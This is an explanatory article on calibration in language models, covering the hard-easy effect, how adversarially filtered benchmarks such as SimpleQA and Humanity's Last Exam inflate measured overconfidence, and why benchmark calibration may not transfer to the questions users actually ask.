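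Part of this pattern arises because accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, suppose several groups of people all have a mean confidence of 75% and would, in the long run, get 75% of such questions right. By luck, some groups score 80% on a particular test and others 70%. The first groups look underconfident by 5 points on a test that looks easy, and the second look overconfident by 5 points on one that looks hard, although no group is biased. Researchers can avoid this by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and the gap on the other half.

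Juslin and colleagues estimated how much of the effect remains after these corrections, using the slope of the gap between confidence and accuracy against accuracy. The slope is 0 if confidence rises as fast as accuracy and −1 if confidence doesn't change with accuracy. Across all the studies, it was −0.72 for selected questions and −0.53 for representative ones. For 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, the slope was −0.63 before correction. It was −0.41 after correcting only for the ends of the scale and −0.42 after only splitting the questions into halves. With both corrections it was −0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27, so it could have been zero. They caution that each correction depends on assumptions, and that errors could build up when the corrections are combined.

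*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) works out mathematically when the effect appears, and concludes that judges of every type show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding it in a person or a model therefore reveals little about how they arrive at their confidence. The effect still matters to a user who asks a model mostly hard questions, because its answers will be wrong more often than its stated confidence suggests.

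### Eleven language models

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025, which are older than today's best. The models gave probabilities for their answers on six sets of questions. Across all six sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident varied with the questions. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time. They did well on SciQ (science questions) and SAT-EN (reading questions from a college admission test), and all except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident on both.

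The overall gap of 9 points therefore depends on the mix of questions. In one of the six sets, HaluEval, the models estimated how likely ready-made answers were to be correct, and about half of those answers were deliberately false. The choice of answers fixed accuracy on this set at 52%, however capable the models were, and the models tended to be overconfident on it. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response. That reduced the logic set from 230 questions to 86, which may not be typical of the rest.

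### LifeEval

The science, reading and logic questions differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set of 808 questions about how long people live. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

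American life tables give the correct probability. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a person of that sex who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and *S<sub>i</sub>* the chance that the person in the question lives to age *i*. If the model guesses age *g* and has to be within *r* years, its chance of being right is

$$p=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i .$$

Because this figure comes from a table, a lucky or unlucky run of answers can't make a set of questions look easier or harder than it is. The difficulty is also clear from the question, since guessing someone's age at death to within a year is harder than guessing it to within 20 years. In the invented example above, the model's confidence could change less than its accuracy because it had no sure way to tell hard questions from easy ones. That explanation is much weaker for the same pattern on LifeEval.

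The models' confidence still rose too little as the questions got easier. When an answer had to be within one year of the correct one, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The probability rose by 82 percentage points and the models' confidence by only 46. The limits of the scale may explain part of this, because a confidence that should be near 10% has more room to be too high than too low.

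The average hides a large difference between the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the six ordinary chat models. In the table, a question's difficulty is 100% minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct.

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
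| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Extra overconfidence for each 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation between confidence and probability of being right | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, so both groups guessed well. They differed mainly in how much they adjusted their confidence to the question. At one extreme, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose by 10 points for every 10 points of difficulty, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, overconfidence rose by half a point.

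It is less clear whether reasoning itself caused the difference, because the two groups also differ in size and training, and Michael and colleagues asked the chat models to reason step by step too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they class as a chat model, adjusted to difficulty better than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4. Michael and colleagues also warn that LifeEval is an unusual task whose results may not carry over to others, and that the models may have seen the life tables during training. The ECE of 0.037 is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated reasoning models are on questions outside life expectancy, such as those in law or medicine.

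### Comparing benchmarks of different difficulty

The hard-easy effect makes it risky to compare calibration figures from different benchmarks. If the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy is larger on one benchmark than on another, a reader might conclude that the model is unreliable on that benchmark's subject, when the questions are simply harder.

Comparing different models on the same benchmark has a similar problem, because a more capable model finds the same questions easier. Suppose three successive models all had a mean confidence of 45% plus 0.4 times their accuracy, like the model at the start of this section. If they scored 55%, 75% and 95%, their gaps would be +12, 0 and −12 points. The second would look perfectly calibrated and the third underconfident, even though confidence responds to difficulty in the same way in all three. A developer who announced the second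 result as an improvement in calibration would be wrong, because the gap closed only through higher accuracy.

A uniform correction doesn't solve this. Subtracting 9 points from every confidence in Michael and colleagues' study would roughly close the overall gap, but it would worsen the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN. An evaluator learns more by measuring the gap at several levels of difficulty, as LifeEval does, and publishing the accuracy next to each gap.

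Equal accuracy alone does not make two benchmarks comparable, because the gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how the questions were chosen, as it did in the matched studies of people.

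## Benchmarks made of questions that models got wrong

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, which left little room to tell them apart. Some benchmark builders now try each candidate question on existing models and keep it only if some of the models get it wrong. This produces an *adversarially collected benchmark*. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which provide two of the best-known demonstrations that language models are overconfident, are both benchmarks of this kind. Their builders chose questions partly because models got them wrong, so some of the measured overconfidence may come from how the questions were chosen.

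### How OpenAI collected SimpleQA

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. A hired trainer wrote a question with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The trainer then read four answers from OpenAI models and marked each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. If none was incorrect, the trainer had to write a new question.

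During most of the collection, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, whose mistakes allowed some easier questions into the benchmark. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) that most questions "had to induce hallucinations" from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because of ambiguous wording or conflicting sources.

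The filter is fairly mild, since a question could stay even if three of the four answers were right. But Wei and colleagues don't report how many questions trainers abandoned at this step, so readers can't work out how much harder the remaining questions are than the ones trainers first thought of.

Wei and colleagues measured calibration on four OpenAI models, whose accuracy ranged from 8.1% (o1-mini) to 42.7% (o1-preview). When asked to state their confidence, all four overstated it. The researchers also ran each question 100 times. The more often a model gave an answer, the more likely it was to be correct, and for o1-preview, accuracy roughly equaled answer frequency. They grouped answers by matching their text, which can count differently worded versions of the same answer separately and make a model seem less confident than it is.

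The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, at first treated the low accuracy as a measure of the models' general ability. Two days later it published a correction, explaining that the benchmark included only questions that at least one of the models used to build it had got wrong, so the scores applied only to particularly hard questions. The corrected article still reports that the models "significantly overestimate their own capabilities", without warning that a filter that lowers accuracy can also widen the overconfidence gap. It also says that accuracy fell short of answer frequency, without mentioning that o1-preview was an exception.

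### What the filter does to a calibrated model

For each question that a calibrated model answers with 90% confidence, let *s* be the chance that a new answer to that question from the model would be right. Calibration requires *s* to average 0.9 across these questions, but *s* can vary from one question to the next.

A benchmark builder now draws four independent answers from the model and keeps the question if at least one is wrong. The chance of that is 1 − *s*⁴. An evaluator later asks the model each surviving question once more. The accuracy is then

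$$A=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(1-s^4)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-s^4]}=\frac{0.9-\mathbb{E}[s^5]}{1-\mathbb{E}[s^4]}.$$

If *s* is 0.9 on every question, the model missed the surviving questions only by chance, and its accuracy on a new attempt is still 90%. If instead *s* is 1 on 90% of the questions and 0 on the rest, only questions the model always gets wrong survive, and its accuracy falls to 0%.

Real success rates probably lie between these extremes. One way to describe them is the Beta(9,1) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and puts most questions near 1, with a tail of harder ones. For this distribution, the average of *s<sup>k</sup>* is 9/(9 + *k*), so

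$$A=\frac{0.9-9/14}{1-9/13}\approx 0.84.$$

Beta(0.9, 0.1) has the same mean, but the model nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong.

| Success rates on questions answered with 90% confidence | Share of questions kept | Accuracy after filtering | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 34% | 90% | 0 |
| Beta(9,1) | 31% | 84% | 6 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 19% | 57% | 33 |
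| 1 on nine in ten, 0 on the rest | 10% | 0% | 90 |

The model is equally well calibrated in every row before filtering. The bias depends on how much the model's success rate varies among questions that it answers with the same confidence. The evaluator also has to collect new answers, because grading one of the four answers used for filtering would give an accuracy of 71% even in the first row.

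Measuring confidence by repeated sampling ties it more closely to the success rate. If a model gives the same answer in 90% of runs, its success rate on that question is 90% if the answer is right and at most 10% if it is wrong. The filter keeps 34% of the questions where the usual answer is right and nearly all of those where it is wrong, so the accuracy of the usual answer falls from 90% to about 76%. At 50% confidence the filter lowers accuracy by at most 2 points, but at 99% it lowers it by 19.

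### When a different model takes the test

Most models tested on a filtered benchmark were not used to filter it. For them, the result of the selection formula depends on whether the filtering model tends to fail on the same questions. Suppose a second model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and 900 are right. The filter keeps 30% of the questions the second model got right and 60% of those it got wrong. That leaves 270 right answers and 60 wrong ones, an accuracy of 82%.

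Wei and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, or 44.5% of those it attempted. The researchers concluded that the benchmark is probably hard for leading models in general. That conclusion is reasonable, but the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the filter. Claude would score low if the facts were obscure to begin with, but also if it shared many of GPT-4's mistakes and the filter had selected for them.

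### A second filter

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona et al., 2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. It found that the original questions strongly reflected the habits of individual trainers. For example, 119 were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. If a model gave 80% confidence to each of its answers to these and got 10% right, they would add almost 2 percentage points to its overconfidence gap on the original SimpleQA. The paper also reduced such clusters, balanced the topics and corrected faulty reference answers.

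SimpleQA Verified filtered the questions again. When several questions shared a source, it preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, and it applied the same test when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics. Finally, it dropped 73 questions that all three models had answered correctly. The research organization Epoch AI has a page on its own runs of the benchmark, also titled *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes the set as "partially filtered" against these models. That is fair, since a question that one or two of them got right could stay.

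The last step allows a fairly direct comparison of filtered and unfiltered questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used in the filtering, scored 58.4% on the 1,073 questions before this step and 55.6% on the 1,000 that remained. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, but Gemini attempted nearly all of them, so its score is close to its accuracy.) If it had answered all 73 discarded questions correctly, its accuracy would have fallen to about 55.4%. So it probably answered almost all of the 73 correctly, as the three older models had.

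Accuracy fell by about 3 points in this comparison, but Haas and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show how calibration changed. If Gemini had been certain of its answers to the 73 questions, removing them would also have lowered its mean confidence, and an overconfidence gap of, say, 20 points would have grown only to about 21. If it had been no more confident on them than on the rest, its overconfidence would have risen by the full 3 points. Repairs to the answer key changed Gemini's score almost as much as the filter did. Accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised its score on the same questions by 1.9 points.

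GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of these changes. Shared errors may explain the lower scores, since GPT-4o was one of the three filtering models and Claude Sonnet 4 is a close relative of another, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relative of the third, scored half a point higher.

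### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions, typically at graduate level, from nearly 1,000 experts. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized it and used a much stricter filter than SimpleQA's. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model answered it correctly. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

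Phan and colleagues then tested eight models. Accuracy ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, and calibration error from 73% to 89%. They measured calibration error with a variant of the ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When a model gets almost every question wrong, this error mostly reflects the model's average confidence.

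Phan and colleagues say that the low accuracy is "partially by design", but they don't give a similar warning about the calibration errors, which they read as a sign that models make things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects to that reading because a model that invented every answer but gave each one 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

GPT-4o had already failed nearly all of these questions once, when contributors submitted them. If it really had a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, it would have got most of them right on the second attempt. It got 2.7% right, so its failures were persistent, as in the bottom rows of the table above. But the model in those rows was calibrated before filtering, so persistent failure doesn't establish that GPT-4o was overconfident on the submitted questions before filtering.

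The number of attempts gives a lower bound on o1's overconfidence before filtering. All or nearly all of the models failed in about 19% of attempts, so o1 can't have been right much more than 81% of the time. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1's mean confidence on the finished exam was 93%. If o1 had been equally confident on the rejected questions, it would have been overconfident by at least about 12 points before filtering, compared with 85 points after. This bound is rough because nobody published o1's confidence on the rejected questions and contributors could try several versions of the same question.

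Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, also tested four OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE mean confidence | HLE calibration error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mean confidence | GSM8K calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
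| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

(The HLE errors are slightly smaller than the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which the formula doesn't allow, so Scale AI probably computed the two in slightly different ways.)

o3 looks like the best calibrated of the four models on HLE and the worst on GSM8K. Its error on HLE was 34%, about the same as the 36% it would have had if its answers had been given random confidence values between 0% and 100%. Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy on HLE. Its error there was lower than the other models' mostly because it was less confident in general, and any model could lower its error that way on a benchmark where nearly every answer is wrong. The two benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in filtering, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the filter.

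Newer models do much better on the exam. An encyclopedia page on *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026, which list Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 45.9% accuracy and 50% calibration error, and Claude Opus 4.6 with 34.4% accuracy and 46% calibration error. The top model on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, updated in September 2026, has 54.8% accuracy and 39% calibration error. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reports a separate set of runs, ranks Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% accuracy but doesn't report its calibration error.

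The next two models with calibration errors on Scale's leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. They answered the same questions about equally well, so the filter can hardly explain such a large difference. The model with the 20% error must give confidence levels that match its accuracy much better on these questions, though o3's results suggest that it might not do so on easier ones.

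Faulty reference answers also add to the apparent overconfidence, because a model that gives the right answer with 100% confidence is marked wrong. Filtering increases the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models solve 90% of the other 980. The filter keeps the 98 sound questions the models missed and all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to 17%. Human review can remove some of these, but after two rounds of auditing, Phan and colleagues still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of HLE's public answers, though not every disagreement is an error.

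### Earlier filters, and a human baseline

The practice is older than SimpleQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, by testing a first batch of questions on GPT-3 and removing most of those it got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on GPT-3. Comparing a model's calibration on the two batches would help show the effect of this filtering, although the writers had learned from the first batch what fooled GPT-3. Haas and colleagues now count TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that are too easy for modern models.

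*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) had writers revise their questions as they wrote, using GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence. Each of the 243 questions is a series of clues that gradually become easier. The writers had to keep the guess wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and the instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. Selecting for confident errors can produce overconfidence more efficiently than selecting for errors alone.

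GRACE, unlike SimpleQA and HLE, comes with results from people on the same questions. Seventeen teams of trivia players competed in live matches, some of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a small open model. A team pressed a buzzer when it was confident enough to answer. The models buzzed with wrong answers more often than the people did, and with right answers less often. In a separate test, players who had the right answer usually buzzed more than half the time, and the models less than 45% of the time. Most players were less accurate than the best models until late in the question, so their advantage came from knowing when to answer.

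The human results make it unlikely that the questions were simply unclear. But the comparison favors people, because the writers looked for GPT-3.5's mistakes and made sure that people could answer by the end. A set built from people's confident mistakes, such as the belief that New York is farther north than Rome, would favor the models. Comparing how often each side buzzes when it is right avoids only part of this problem. Selecting questions only by correctness wouldn't change the confidence of the right answers, but the writers could also see GPT-3.5's confidence.

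The effect of such a filter can also fade. TrickMe is an earlier set of trivia questions that writers developed against the models of 2019. Sung and colleagues report that GPT-4 reaches 80% accuracy on TrickMe after seeing only 60% of the clues, and that models are two to four times as accurate on it as on GRACE. Newer models evidently don't share many of the errors that the older filter selected for.

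### Does the filter create the overconfidence or reveal it?

One defense of these benchmarks is that they test models where overconfidence does the most harm. Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly niche knowledge, and people do ask about minor awards and small towns. A model can often detect from the question alone that a fact is obscure. If it is still highly confident on such questions and usually wrong, it is failing to use that information, which is a fault regardless of how the benchmark was built.

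The objection is that the builders selected questions because models had answered them wrongly, not because they were obscure. Among equally obscure questions, this favors the ones a model happens not to know. Even a model that adjusted its confidence perfectly for obscurity would look overconfident on the selected questions.

SimpleQA's results suggest that the filter doesn't explain all of the miscalibration. On the same filtered questions, o1-preview's stated confidence was too high, while its answer frequency was about right. Filtering can lower accuracy, but it can't make two measures of confidence in the same answers disagree as much as these did, so at least one of them must also be miscalibrated on the unfiltered questions. It could be either one. If the filter lowered o1-preview's accuracy a lot, stated confidence might have been about right before filtering and answer frequency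 too low.

Research on people also suggests that selection explains only part of overconfidence. In the matched studies described earlier, people were about twice as overconfident on hard questions that someone had chosen as on equally hard questions drawn at random. The ratio may differ for language models, but it would be surprising if selection explained all of their overconfidence or none of it.

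With little extra work, a benchmark builder could measure how much of the models' measured overconfidence comes from the filter. The filtering models already answer every candidate question, so the builder would only have to record their confidence, set aside a random sample of questions before filtering, and put both the sample and the filtered questions through the same human review. Overconfidence on the random sample would be the models' own overconfidence on questions of that kind, and the difference between the two sets would be the filter's contribution. Without such a sample, the calibration errors on SimpleQA and HLE are better for comparing models of similar accuracy than for estimating how overconfident a model is on rare facts in general.

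## From benchmark questions to the questions users ask

The *deployment distribution* is the set of questions that a system's users ask it, together with how often they ask each one. People who read that a model is calibrated usually want to know how far to trust its answers to those questions. The calibration figures discussed so far come from benchmarks, whose questions someone wrote or chose for testing.

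### What people ask

A SimpleQA question is one line long, has a single answer and makes sense on its own. A tenant, by contrast, might paste in three pages of a lease and ask, "Can they do this?" The answer depends on who "they" are and which country's law applies. The tenant may then ask, "What if I've already signed?", which can't be understood without the earlier messages, and a mistake in the first reply will probably carry over into the second. Before calculating how often the model is right, an evaluator has to decide whether this exchange counts as one question or two.

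Many requests have no answer to check. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzes conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share. Writing made up 38.32% of the work-related conversations, and 39.64% in Signals, a comparison dataset. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) also found that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used ChatGPT heavily for writing at work. If a model drafts a polite refusal to a customer, "80% likely to be correct" has no meaning until someone defines what makes a draft correct.

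The mix varies between groups of users. Outside work, practical guidance accounted for 7.74% of the Australian conversations, much less than in Signals. Language varies too. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) counted 45 languages in an early set of conversations, with English the most common, followed by Chinese, Korean, French and Spanish. News was among the main topics in that set, whereas SimpleQA's builders asked for questions whose answers wouldn't change over time.

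A product's design also affects what people ask. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants could talk to ChatGPT about anything. Among them, those who had a voice mode with an engaging manner made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than the others. Adding such a mode could therefore change the system's calibration over its deployment distribution without changing the model's knowledge.

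Measuring what users ask is error-prone. *How People Use ChatGPT* sorts conversations with automatic classifiers. The classifier for purpose (work, coursework or personal) scored 0.82 against 194 hand-labeled conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The classifier for manner of use scored 0.55, and only 35% of the conversations it labeled as self-expression were self-expression.

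### Changed questions and changed success rates

Let *s(x)* be a model's chance of answering question *x* correctly and *c(x)* its confidence. In *covariate shift*, people ask the same questions in different proportions, but *s(x)* and *c(x)* stay the same for each question. The value of *s(x)* can also change if the model gains a search tool, the developer's instructions (the system prompt) require very short answers, earlier messages mislead the model, or the correct answer changes.

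Write *D* for the benchmark, *T* for the deployment distribution, and *s′* and *c′* for the success rate and confidence in deployment. The overconfidence gap then changes by

$$G_T-G_D=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[c-s]-\mathbb{E}_D[c-s]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[(c'-c)-(s'-s)]}_{\text{changed success rates}} .$$

The covariate shift term is zero for a model whose confidence equals its success rate on every question. The other term is zero only if, on average, the model's confidence changes as much as its success rate, which good calibration on the benchmark doesn't guarantee.

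Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about settled history and half are about who holds public office. Two models are each right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the office-holder questions. Model A gives 80% confidence to every answer, while model B gives 90% to its history answers and 70% to its office-holder answers. Users ask four questions about office-holders for every one about history. Then elections bring in new office-holders, and both models' accuracy on those questions falls to 50% while their confidence stays the same.

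| Questions | Accuracy | Model A's gap, in points | Model B's gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, before the elections | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Users' questions, before the elections | 74% | +6 | 0 |
| Benchmark, after the elections | 70% | +10 | +10 |
| Users' questions, after the elections | 58% | +22 | +16 |

Changing the mix of questions alone worsens calibration only for model A, whose confidence doesn't depend on the kind of question. The elections worsen calibration for both models, and more so on users' questions than on the benchmark, because users ask more about office-holders.

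Either change can invalidate a calibration claim, but the two require different fixes. After covariate shift, the benchmark's graded answers are still valid, so an evaluator can give more weight to the kinds of question that users ask. If success rates have changed, the old grades are out of date and someone has to grade new answers.

The line between the two depends on what counts as the question. If the question includes everything the model receives, such as the system prompt and earlier messages, then a long conversation is a different question, and its effect counts as covariate shift. This doesn't help an evaluator whose benchmark contains no long conversations, because the evaluator has no graded answers from them to reweight.

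### Transfer between sets of questions

In several experiments from 2026, researchers adjusted a model's confidence, or a rule for using it, on one set of questions and tested the result on another. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) worked with language models that judge which of two responses a person would prefer, one way to grade writing that has no answer key. Such judges are often wrong, so the researchers kept only the verdicts whose uncertainty fell below a threshold. They chose the threshold using labeled pairs, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the verdicts they kept.

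To set the threshold, the method adds 0.1 to a total for every right verdict kept on the labeled pairs and subtracts 0.9 for every wrong one. It then takes the loosest threshold that leaves the total at 1 or more. Any total above zero means fewer than 10% of the kept verdicts were wrong, and the extra margin allows for the next, unseen pair. The guarantee requires new pairs to be *exchangeable* with the labeled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order.

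Badshah and colleagues tested four open models on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using human preferences as the answer key. When the threshold and the test pairs came from the same benchmark, the error rate was at or just below 10%. When the threshold came from RewardBench, the easiest of the three, the error rate on the other two was between 14.9% and 20.3%. Thresholds from the harder benchmarks were stricter than necessary on RewardBench, where the error rate was between 3.5% and 6.7%.

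The largest error came from Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena. With a threshold set on Chatbot Arena, the system kept 55.2% of the model's verdicts, and 9.9% of those were wrong. With the RewardBench threshold, it kept 97.7%, and 20.3% of those were wrong, which is hardly better than keeping every verdict. On RewardBench, the Chatbot Arena threshold discarded 28.7% of the verdicts, while RewardBench's own threshold discarded only 1.8%.

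Badshah and colleagues say that thresholds transfer between benchmarks of similar difficulty, such as Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. This slightly overstates the result, since three of the four models exceeded 10% error on MT-Bench with a Chatbot Arena threshold, the worst at 12.2%. Covariate shift may not fully explain any of these errors, because the benchmarks gathered their preferences in different ways, and the same verdict on the same pair might count as right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

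Finlay and colleagues studied the confidence that models state in words. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers, and rewarded them for right answers and for accurate confidence. On other mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger. These figures are slightly too low, because the researchers used the same test problems to pick which version of each model to report.

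The larger model's ECE was 0.025 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and 0.111 on TriviaQA. It answered 58% of the GPQA questions and 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so difficulty can't explain why its calibration error was four times as large on trivia. The gap is possibly because GPQA, like mathematics, tests reasoning, while trivia mostly tests recall. The smaller model was about equally well calibrated on the two sets, with ECEs of 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA.

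On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% right, the ECE rose to 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger. Models trained only to answer correctly did far worse, at 0.789 and 0.942, so the calibration training kept much of its benefit. But the ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence could have been as high as 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger.

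A 30-billion-parameter comparison model, which stated its confidence only before reasoning, looked just as good on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.023. But its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A model that gave 80.5% confidence to every answer would have had almost exactly the same ECE on all four sets.

| Question set | Comparison model's accuracy | ECE if it always said 80.5% | Measured ECE |
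|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.191 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.184 | 0.183 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 |

This is the constant model from the start of the discussion, or very close to it. If tested only on mathematics, it would have tied with the best model in the study.

### Translated questions and local questions

Developers often test a model in another language by translating an English benchmark, so the questions still cover the same facts. Speakers of that language also ask about their own towns and politicians. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately on each kind of question in Marathi, a language of western India. He translated 750 TriviaQA questions, and three native speakers used Marathi news reports to write 201 new ones, such as which city a party leader was touring in 2023.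 The models stated their confidence before and after answering.

| ECE | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA in English | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| TriviaQA in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation hardly affected GPT-5.4 and moderately affected Claude, but the local questions sharply raised both models' errors. A translated benchmark could therefore make a model look much safer for Marathi speakers than it is.

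Kale cautions that locality may not be the only cause, because the two sets differ in other ways. The local questions concern news events, and native speakers graded the answers by hand with partial credit, whereas the TriviaQA answers were graded automatically. If the models also got fewer of the local questions right, the hard-easy effect would account for some of the difference.

### New agents on the same tasks

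*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* nearly isolates a change in success rates, because it keeps the tasks fixed and changes the system that attempts them. It covers 4,989 runs by ten coding agents on the same 500 software tasks. The forecasting program trains on runs by nine agents and then monitors runs by the tenth. It predicts success or failure as soon as it gives either outcome a probability of at least 95%.

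Across all the agents, the program's forecasts of success had a mean confidence of 96.6% and were overconfident by only 1.9 points. But only 78.3% of its 235 forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini came true, and those forecasts were overconfident by 18.6 points. All of Gemini 3 Pro's runs in the test data succeeded, but the program forecast failure for 25 of them, with a mean confidence of 96%.

Some of this happens because agents differ in how often they succeed. Adjusting for each agent's true success rate removed more than half of the pooled error of the failure forecasts, but only about a quarter of GPT-5 mini's error on success forecasts. The adjustment also requires the new agent's results, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

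The audit then left out two agents at a time and applied one program to both, so that differences in training couldn't explain differences in their errors. Across the eligible pairs, the median difference in error was 0.018 for forecasts of success and 0.039 for forecasts of failure, both below the 0.05 threshold set in advance as a sign of a broad problem. But two large errors persisted whichever other agent was left out. Forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini were overconfident by about 14 points, and forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 11.

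The audit couldn't confirm either error on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, where the program made no forecasts of success for GPT-5 mini. Confidence learned from other agents seems to carry over well to most new agents and badly to a few. A developer has to grade some of a new agent's runs to find out how well it carries over to that agent.

### Missing labels

Calibration on users' real questions is hard to measure because those questions come without an answer key. Even for 201 short factual questions, Kale needed three people to write the questions with supporting sources, and two more to check the reference answers and the grades. Grading an answer to the tenant's question about the lease would require a lawyer.

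User complaints are a biased sample of a model's answers because users report wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a calibrated model gives 10,000 answers with 80% confidence, so 8,000 are right and 2,000 are wrong. Users report 5% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 0.5% of the right ones. The developer receives 100 wrong answers and 40 right ones, an accuracy of 29%. If the developer instead counts every answer without a complaint as correct, accuracy is 98.6%. Both figures are far from 80%, and the developer can't correct them without knowing how often users notice mistakes.

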